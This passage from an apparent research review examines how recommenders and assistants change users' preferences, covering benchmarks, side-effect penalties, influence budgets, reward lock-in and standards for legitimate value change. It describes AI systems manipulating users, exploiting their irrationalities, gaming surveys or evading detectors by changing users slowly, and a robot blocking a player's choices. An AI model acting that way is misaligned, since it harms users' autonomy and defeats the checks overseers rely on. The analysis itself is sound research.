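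Real people would probably be harder to predict than simulated users. Carroll and colleagues expect real users' preferences to depend on beliefs about the world as well as on the feed, so a company might need far more data, from more varied recommenders. The researchers also set up the simulation so that the recommender would benefit from manipulating users, which may not be true on every platform. Their method defines a user's preferences as whatever explains the user's next pick, and these may differ from what the user wants in the long term.

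### What recent benchmarks measure

Several benchmarks from 2026 include users whose preferences change. In *HorizonBench* (2026), a program first generates a user's changing preferences, then writes months of conversations to match. The researchers therefore know when and why each preference changed, which nobody can tell from real conversations. The assistant has to work out what the user wants now, and a preference can change before the user mentions it.

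*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests the memory of personal agents, which handle a user's messages, files and schedule over long periods. The agents must learn from a user's reactions how the user wants them to behave, such as when to ask before acting, and notice when those preferences change. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tests how well assistants follow preferences over long interactions, but leaves changing preferences to future work.

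An assistant can do well on such tests while causing changes in real users. In *HorizonBench*, preferences change because of events in the user's life, such as a new job, so the benchmark cannot measure whether the assistant's own answers changed them. To measure that, the benchmark would have to let the answers affect the simulated user's later preferences, in ways based on evidence from real people.

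The recommender simulator *CoSimRec* (2026) gives its simulated users interests, opinions, memories and susceptibility to influence. It measures how much content from coordinated accounts reaches ordinary users and how much they engage with it, but not how much that content changes them.

### Side effects on beliefs

A penalty covers only the changes someone has listed. For example, an app penalized for reducing the number of topics in a reader's click record incurs no penalty for a change in the reader's interests that has not yet affected clicks. Even a complete description of the physical surroundings would omit what people believe about those surroundings.

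Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, extend a method for avoiding physical side effects to changes in knowledge or belief. In their setting, a robot completes its task, then a person acts. The robot gets its usual reward r, weighted by α₁. At the end it also gets

γ × α₂ × E[V(h, s)]

Here s is the final state of the world, h is everything the person has observed, and V is the reward the person can then expect from their own task. The weights γ and α₂ set how much V counts. The person's observations matter because two people in identical kitchens will act differently if only one knows where the dishes are.

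Klassen and colleagues tested this approach in a simulated kitchen where the person cannot see the robot's actions or look inside closed cupboards. They compared it with an ordinary robot and with one that considers the person's reward but assumes the person can see everything. The numbers measure the extra burden on the person.

| What can go wrong | Ordinary robot | Robot that assumes the person sees everything | New method |
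|---|---|---|---|
| The robot moves the dishes the person needs | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| The robot moves the utensils the person needs | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| The robot moves the dishes, and the person checks only one cupboard | Person cannot finish | 0 | 0 |
| The robot knocks over a wet-floor sign | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| The robot leaves a cupboard open, and the person finds expired food and eats it | −8 | −8 | 0 |

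In the first two cases, the robot assigns equal probability to the person needing the dishes and needing the utensils. The ordinary robot leaves both in the corner cupboard, so the person loses an average of 3.5 points. With the weight of 4.01 used in the experiments, this would be a loss of about 14 for a robot with the new method. That robot would lose only 4 by putting everything back, so it does.

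The last case shows that a true belief can also cause harm. The person learns that there is food in the cupboard but does not realise that it has expired.

Klassen and colleagues wrote the person's possible policies by hand, and they acknowledge that learning these from real people is an important challenge. Their method also penalises a false belief only if it lowers the person's expected reward. A similar news app could lose points if a misleading article made a reader miss a council vote, provided the app's model of the reader included wanting to vote. But the method treats the reader's goals as fixed, so it would not penalise the app for making the reader stop caring about the council.

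### An influence budget

A limit on preference change can cover that case. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose one as part of a theoretical framework for AI systems that affect what people want. They compare the user's expected preference state θ under the agent's policy π with its expected value under a baseline policy π₀, using a distance measure d:

Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t under π], E[θ_t under π₀])

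The agent may use a policy only if it keeps within two limits:

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Suppose a reader divides their interest equally between football and science, and would keep doing so under the baseline policy. At each step, the news program moves 0.1 of the reader's interest from science to football. The distance is the amount of interest moved, and the total influence budget, B, is 0.2.

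| Step | Football | Science | Distance from baseline | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The program exceeds the cap of 0.2 at the second step, even though it has made only two shifts of 0.1, because the formula adds the reader's full distance from the baseline at every step. A change therefore adds more to the total the longer it lasts. If the program stopped after the first shift and the reader's interests stayed at 0.6 and 0.4, the total would still reach 0.2 at the second step and exceed the cap at the third. To stay within the cap, the program would have to move the reader back towards science. A company that wants to limit only new influence could count each shift once, in which case the program would reach the cap at the second step and exceed it at the third.

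The result also depends on the distance measure. Kanwal and Tran mention the L¹ distance, which adds up the sizes of the changes in all topics. Moving 0.1 from science to football would then count as 0.2, so the first shift would use the whole budget.

Kanwal and Tran intend the cap per step to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline. A δ_max of 0.3 would let the program move the reader by 0.3 in a single step, while a δ_max of 0.1 would prevent it from ever moving the reader further than 0.1, however slowly. To limit speed, a company would have to cap the difference between each step's change in preferences and the change under the baseline.

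The formula also compares averages, which can hide changes in opposite directions. If a policy is equally likely to move the reader 0.3 towards football or 0.3 towards science, the reader's expected preferences stay at 0.5 for each topic. The measured distance is zero, although the reader is certain to change.

### What the budget misses

Now suppose the reader also cares about local politics, but the company asks only how they would divide their time between football and science. The reader's true interests change as follows:

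| Step | Football | Science | Politics | True distance | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The reader loses all interest in politics, and the true total change of 0.3 exceeds the cap. But the company measures no change, because the reader still divides their time equally between football and science. If the program gains from narrowing the reader's interests, the cap even favors this route, because changes in the reader's interest in football or science would count toward it and the loss of interest in politics does not.

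The company also has to choose a baseline. If the reader's interest in football would have risen from 0.5 to 0.6 with random articles, a program that brings it to 0.6 uses none of the budget if the baseline is the random feed, but uses 0.1 at that step if the baseline is the reader's original interests. Random recommendations also influence users. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, they moved users' preferences in the opposite direction from the ordinary recommenders.

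Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline depends on the context. Minimal intervention might suit some systems, but an educational system's influence might be better compared with a human tutor's. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention fails if a person's preferences are already changing in a harmful direction, for instance because of an addiction. A program that helped the person recover would use up its budget, while one that did nothing would use none.

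The company would also have to estimate the baseline from a held-out group or from a model of preference dynamics. A held-out group gives an average across readers, which is not enough to enforce a budget for each one. A model can make individual estimates, but enforcing a budget requires knowing the size of a change. Carroll and colleagues' networks were much better at ranking recommenders than at estimating how much the harmful ones had changed people. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the distance, caps or baseline, and they report no experiments.

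### Asking can change the answer

People often form a preference only when somebody asks them about it. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people's preferences depended on whether they had to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. They conclude that measuring a preference is a way of influencing it. A reader who has to rate their interest in science every three months may start to read more science.

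A held-out group that answers the same questions solves part of this problem. If the questions raise interest in science by 2 points in both groups, the difference between the groups stays the same. But the questions may have a larger effect on people who use the ordinary feed, perhaps because they remind readers of what they have been missing. To check, the company can ask only half of each group at the start and everyone at the end. Suppose the final averages are:

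| | Reference feed | Ordinary feed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked at the start and the end | 58 | 54 | −4 |
| Asked only at the end | 56 | 50 | −6 |

The ordinary feed lowers interest in science by 6 points among readers who, like most users, answer no early questions. A company that surveyed everyone at the start would have found a drop of only 4 points. The readers in the second row do not need a starting survey, because random assignment makes the groups similar at the start on average. But without one, the company cannot calculate how much each of these readers changed.

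### When a measure becomes a target

Mitchell and colleagues propose using long-term measurements as constraints or rewards when training chatbots. This could discourage slow harms that ordinary ratings miss, but it would also give the agent a reason to influence the measurements. If the news program earned a reward for survey answers about science, it could show an exciting science article just before each survey and football the rest of the time, which would improve the answers but might not make the reader more interested in science.

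A penalty can fail in the same way. An agent penalized for large monthly changes in users' survey answers could learn to change users slowly, much as Uesato and colleagues' apple-collecting agent learned to evade its detector. It could also learn to change users in ways the survey does not cover.

The company could instead keep the survey out of training and use it only to check the finished system. This removes the agent's direct incentive, but the problem can return through selection, as it did with population-based training, if the company trains many versions and always releases the one with the best survey results. It would be safer to use some questions for training or selection, keep others for an independent check, and change the questions from time to time. Changing them would make results somewhat harder to compare across years.

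### A model of the user's weaknesses

An agent that can predict how people change is also better able to change them. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that a recommender poses an inevitable risk of user tampering if its measure of success is engagement and it can learn how a recommendation affects the success of later ones. The networks that Carroll and colleagues trained could supply that knowledge. When the researchers used them to train a long-term recommender without a penalty, its true total was 3.36, lower than the 6.33 of the version trained directly on the simulated users. When the recommender had a penalty, the same networks helped produce a total of 15.52.

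Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, used a simulation to examine what is most dangerous for an algorithm to know. Each day, a recommender picks one of 1,000 videos for a user, and succeeds if the user watches it to the end. Five features of each video relate to the user's preferences, such as genre and storyline. Another five relate to irrationalities, such as a weakness for cliffhangers. The probability that the user finishes the video is

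exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is its distance from their irrationalities. The user benefits only from the match with their preferences. A video is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to them, and doing something else is worth 0, so the video is worth watching only if Δ_R² is less than 0.1.

Gorman and Armstrong averaged the results over 150 simulated users. A recommender that started with full knowledge of users' preferences and irrationalities got them to finish about 77 per cent of videos, but left them worse off by about 2.4 points per day. When a recommender always chose the video users would most prefer, users finished only 46 per cent of its videos but were about 3 points better off.

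The other recommenders also had the objective of maximising finished videos, but started with less information. At first, the one with information only about preferences did the least harm, because it could succeed only by offering videos that suited the user, while the one with information only about irrationalities did the most. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an algorithm to have information about people's irrationalities than about their values.

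This is a reason to be careful about which data an agent receives, but the advantage was temporary. Each recommender used whether users finished its videos to learn the information it lacked, and all of them moved towards the same loss of about 2.4 points. In the long run, the objective mattered more than what the recommenders knew at the start. The simulated users' preferences never changed, so the experiment is about exploiting people's weaknesses, not changing their values.

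A model may learn users' vulnerabilities even if its developers refuse to measure them. In *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities*, Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl (2023) warn that a recommender trained on ordinary behaviour may unintentionally represent conditions such as depression or gambling addiction. They call for methods that detect such representations and check whether a system treats vulnerable groups differently. An auditor may need data on who is vulnerable to make that check, but could store the data separately so that the recommender cannot use them to choose what to show.

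### Privacy and outside audits

To measure long-term changes in users, a company must collect and keep sensitive information, including users' past answers about what they value. Mitchell and colleagues note that people may reveal more in free text than they agreed to share, even if the company removes their names. They suggest techniques such as local differential privacy, which adds random noise to each person's data before the company receives it.

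Adding random noise to survey answers makes small changes harder to detect. Suppose each reader's phone sends a true answer to "Are you interested in science?" half the time and a random yes or no the other half. If 60 per cent of one group and 55 per cent of another are interested, the company receives a yes from 55 per cent of the first group and 52.5 per cent of the second. The difference is half as large, so the survey needs about four times as many people to detect it.

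Without such protection, people who worry about privacy may change their behaviour. *Position Paper on Simulating Privacy Dynamics in Recommender Systems* (2021) proposes simulated users who avoid items that would reveal something sensitive. If real users do this, a model of preference dynamics could misclassify their caution as a loss of interest. For example, a reader who stops opening articles about depression may still want to read them.

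Outside researchers could check a company's measurements, but they often lack access. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that most large platforms keep their recommenders secret, and that Twitter withheld its models' weights when it published parts of its code. Companies also have little reason to publish evidence of manipulation by their own systems. *Why am I seeing this?* (2025) partly addresses the lack of access with a method that identifies which kind of recommender a platform uses from users' interactions alone. An auditor could use it to detect a change of recommender, but would still need to survey users to find out whether the change had affected what they value.

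## Which changes in a user's values an agent may cause

Suppose the company behind the news app surveys its readers for a year and finds that the front page has lowered their interest in science by 6 points. The company could not tell from that figure alone whether the app had harmed anyone. A good biology teacher may change a pupil's interests by far more, and therapy often aims to change what a patient wants. An influence budget would restrict both the teacher and the app. In their work on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot.

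Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that an AI system should neither change values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes to them. A company that kept all its readers' interests constant would avoid causing illegitimate changes but would also prevent every legitimate one.

### One example and two opposite judgements

Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100. A workout gives her energy, and she then rates nudges at +100, including any she might get when she is tired again. If the trainer leaves her alone, she goes back to being tired.

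The numbers and transitions are the same as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana, but few would want a system to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. A rule based only on the ratings and how they change has to treat both cases alike, so anyone who holds both opinions will disagree with it in one case.

Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument depends partly on what the description leaves out, such as the fact that conspiracy theories are usually false. But they doubt that designers could include everything relevant, and they think it plausible that a company would learn similar ratings from users like Diana and users like Bob.

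### Eight objectives for changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an agent whose user's preferences can change. The table shows each objective applied over at least three steps to Diana, who starts out tired.

| Objective | What the agent maximises | Whose preferences count | What the trainer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The total score, with each step judged by the preferences Diana has at that step | Her current self at each moment | Nudges her |
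| Final reward | The total score, judged by her preferences at the end | Her final self | Nudges her |
| Initial reward | The total score, judged by her preferences at the start | Her initial self | Leaves her alone |
| Natural shifts reward | The total score, with each step judged by the preferences she would have had without the agent | The self she would have been | Leaves her alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only with policies that do not alter how her preferences develop | Her current self, free of the agent's influence | Leaves her alone |
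| Myopic reward | The score of the next step only, judged by her current preferences | Her present self | Leaves her alone |
| Privileged reward | The total score, judged by one set of preferences that the designers choose | Whichever self they choose | Nudges her if they choose the energised Diana |
| ParetoUD | No single score: the policy must be at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences she could have, and no other such policy may be better for one set without being worse for another | All her possible selves, each with a veto | Leaves her alone |

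The trainer can only act by nudging Diana, so an objective that stops it from nudging her makes it useless. The same objectives protect Bob, whereas an agent that maximizes real-time or final reward turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Privileged reward can give the desired result for both users, but only if the designers decide separately for each one which version of that user has the right values.

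Real-time reward also adds up ratings from different selves as if they used the same scale. If Bob hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could rate exposure far below −100, low enough to outweigh all the later ratings. But the converted Bob could raise his own ratings in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

An agent whose objective leads it to leave Bob alone can still exert unwanted influence in other cases. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He doesn't pursue it, but an assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and rates it at −10 per step. An agent with the initial-reward objective keeps him writing because he originally wanted to be a poet. So does an agent with natural shifts reward, because he would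 have kept his ambition without the assistant. An agent with myopic reward also pushes him into poetry, since its reward depends only on his present ambition.

Giving every possible self a veto does not rule out questionable influence. In another example, a man drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and rates his situation at −1. An agent can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three units and drinks two. ParetoUD selects this policy because every self he could become prefers drinking two units to drinking one. But he then rates his situation at −5, because he is anxious and still misses his target. The anxiety does not affect the comparison, because each self's rating includes the same amount of it whether he drinks one unit or two.

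Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept an agent that may do very little or make a difficult moral judgement about which influence is acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic because people usually manage to help others acceptably without a general theory of how to treat someone whose preferences change.

### Lock-in

Holding an agent to a user's initial preferences can entrench those preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, by analogy with the worry that advanced AI could fix a society's values in place. In their example, a user called Charlie initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A company fits a reward model to his preferences and trains a therapy chatbot to score well on it over long simulated conversations. The chatbot is then likely to encourage those thoughts, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

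An agent may also prevent a user from changing. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a robot helps a human player who initially cares about the team's score and about delivering finished dishes, but not about handling onions. The player comes to like whatever tasks they do. If they put an onion in a pot, they will start to prefer handling onions and will deliver fewer dishes, which lowers the robot's score because that score is based on the player's initial preferences. The robot therefore has an incentive to block the player from the onions, even when picking one up would help the team.

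In the news app, freezing the preferences in the score removes the incentive to change the user's preferences. It does not remove the robot's incentive, because the player's later preferences still affect the player's actions, which affect the score. A path-specific objective would remove the robot's incentive.

### Assistants that hold users to the past while norms move

An assistant may hold its user back even if it keeps updating its model of them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study this with a mathematical model and simulations of 1,000 pairs of users and assistants. In the simplest version, one user has values V, the assistant has a model M of those values, and E stands for the values that best suit current social conditions. The values change at these rates:

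change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

The assistant pulls the user towards its model with strength α, while experience pulls the user towards current conditions with strength w. The assistant updates its model at rate λ. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but in the equations it is how strongly the assistant influences the user.

If conditions drift steadily at speed v, the user ends up behind them by

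v(α + λ) / (λw)

The gap between the user and the assistant's model settles at v/λ, which does not depend on α. The table applies these formulas to the paper's default settings (v = 0.002, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05). The last column uses the paper's formula for how likely a user is to rely on the assistant, which depends only on that gap.

| Strength of influence (α) | User's distance from current conditions | Gap between user and assistant | Reliance on assistant |
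|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 99.8% |

With the strongest influence, the user lags six times as far behind their surroundings as with none, but the assistant fits the user equally well in both cases. A company that measured only this fit would detect no problem. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, because users keep relying on an assistant that matches them while both lag behind their surroundings. They prove that, for one user and a steady drift, increasing α always increases the combined error of user and assistant.

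Updating the assistant's model faster keeps the user closer to current conditions. If α stays at 0.5 but λ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the user's distance falls from 0.24 to 0.08. Tomašev and colleagues also propose reducing the assistant's influence whenever the user is far from current conditions and restoring it once the user has caught up. In their simulations, this let users adapt after a sudden change in norms. However, if the assistant did not also update its model faster, the old model pulled users back when the assistant's influence was restored.

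People's values help shape norms, so the effect can spread to norms too. If norms adjust to people's values as quickly as people's values adjust to norms, then by the paper's formula outside forces move society at half the speed they would if people's values did not affect norms. With assistants whose influence α equals their update rate λ, the speed falls from half to a third.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that current conditions show the right direction for values to change. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish useful change from harmful change, and that holding people to their earlier values might protect them if, for example, society were abandoning human rights. Their adaptive assistant would hold people to those values less strongly in that case too. The work also has no data from real users, so it shows how an assistant could slow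 changes in people's values, but not how much any existing assistant does so.

### Endorsement that the change itself produced

Relying on a user's later approval instead of their initial preferences raises a difficulty, which Carroll and colleagues illustrate with a user called Alice. She has health problems, so she asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. But the company has trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging healthy habits. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt. She is truly satisfied and approves of what the assistant did, although she would have been horrified by it at the start.

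Alice's approval is sincere, but she gives it only because the assistant changed her. Judged by final reward, the assistant has succeeded. Weighing the values of her different selves would not fully solve the problem. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whom Tomašev and colleagues cite, argues that people whose values change should give weight to the values of their past, present and expected future selves. But an agent that followed this rule and counted a future Alice it had shaped could still gain by making her easy to please.

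### Preferences about preferences

Alice preferred salad, but she also expected to want fast food, and in her first request she asked the assistant not to give in. This request expressed a meta-preference, which is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure also has one, for instance when they enjoy a film but wish they did not. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that an agent needs to know a user's meta-preferences to tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones.

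Ashton and Franklin criticise frozen preference models, penalties for preference shifts and path-specific objectives for ignoring meta-preferences. Some users like the way certain content changes them, so an agent that avoids all such changes fails them. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out on a whole cuisine. A food recommender that kept his tastes fixed would leave him with a preference he wants to lose.

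People also care how their preferences change, and Ashton and Franklin call these attitudes preference-change preferences. The mushroom-hater might be happy to acquire the taste by trying good recipes but object to an app that trained it into him without his knowledge. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites an argument that hidden methods of changing people's preferences interfere with their autonomy because they cannot correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences.

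Click records do not show any of this. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof that nobody can infer both a person's preferences and their rationality from observation without assumptions about what the person ought to want. Ashton and Franklin therefore suggest asking the user. If a recommender could predict how an item would change a user, it could ask for consent first, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show users what it has inferred about them, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let them reject the inference.

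This works well for Alice at first, because an assistant that respected her wish to want healthy food would not try to lessen her concern about what she eats. But Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could aim to change the user's meta-preferences, then change their preferences with apparent permission. If the assistant first persuaded Alice that people who worry about food are vain, she might consent to every later change.

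A company could judge Alice's consent by the meta-preferences she had at the start, but this would again risk lock-in. The risk may be smaller, since work cited by Ashton and Franklin suggests that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But a chronic illness can change even that wish, and an assistant that ignored the change would serve the person badly. Franklin and colleagues also warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, as when a reader loves gossip and only slightly regrets it.

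### How the change came about

In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann instead judges a change by its process. She considers it illegitimate if the person was unable to direct it and correct its course, or if something significantly impeded their ability to do so. Her example is an assistant that has to guess what its user wants to eat. It can improve its guesses by narrowing the user's tastes until they always ask for a burger and fries. The user loses richer preferences without any real part in the decision, even if neither the assistant nor its designers meant any harm.

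By this standard, the change in Alice's values was illegitimate if the assistant never told her what it was doing, however pleased she is with the change now, because she could not direct a process she did not know about. Good teaching is different because a student who can question the teacher, read other books or drop the course keeps some control.

The answer is less clear if the assistant is open about its methods. Suppose it tells Alice every week that it is trying to make her worry less, and offers a button that stops it. She might have pressed the button in the first week, but by the tenth she no longer wants to, though she still can. A supporter of Ammann's standard could count the loss of her wish to correct the change as an impediment, but would then need to explain why ordinary persuasion, which also removes the wish to go back, is legitimate. The test may be more useful early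 on, when an assistant can pause and ask while Alice still has her original reasons for refusing.

Ammann also claims that systems built to predict people tend to make them more predictable, which often simplifies their values. A commenter who had worked on natural preference shifts disagreed, arguing that most recommenders pick whatever a user is most likely to engage with now, and that clickbait can get that engagement while making the user's later behaviour harder to predict. Ammann replied that the pressure comes from prediction together with the economic conditions in which companies use it. The commenter added that the problem would remain even if every company were benevolent, because it is so hard to specify exactly which changes are legitimate.

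The same commenter defended judging an agent by the preferences a user would have had without it. This standard would stop the agent from driving people into states they would otherwise have condemned, but it would also forbid some beneficial changes that only the agent could bring about. It would handle Alice's case correctly if she would have gone on valuing her health without the agent. But the example of the unhappy poet shows that this standard can still leave the actual person miserable.

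### Approval on reflection

Another standard is what users would approve of if they could judge under better conditions. Carroll and colleagues trace it to ideal observer theory, in which the right evaluation is the one a fully informed, impartial and calm person would make. They also cite a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, to rely on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. This standard can discount a mistaken endorsement without defaulting to the user's original opinion. If Alice approves of her new diet because she underestimates its effect on her health, accurate information should change her mind.

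No one can turn a user into an ideal observer, who one philosopher cited by Carroll and colleagues thought would have to know everything. A company could give Alice medical advice, a week to think and a summary of what the assistant did, but it would still have to guess how close her answer was to the one she would give as an ideal observer. If the company used its own assistant to prepare the summary, the assistant could also influence her answer.

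More information may also fail to settle the matter. Suppose Alice now knows exactly how her diet will affect her but cares less about a long life than she used to. Given the same facts and a week to think, the original Alice would still reject the change, while the new Alice would accept it. They would still disagree about how much a long life matters, so the company has to decide whose judgment to follow after reflection.

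Franklin and colleagues add that the conditions for good reflection are themselves meta-preferences. People who want their choices to be calm and well informed will accept the test, but others feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. Alice may once have trusted her plans more than her appetite, but if the assistant has taught her to trust her appetite, she can reject a week of calm thought as the wrong way to decide what she wants.
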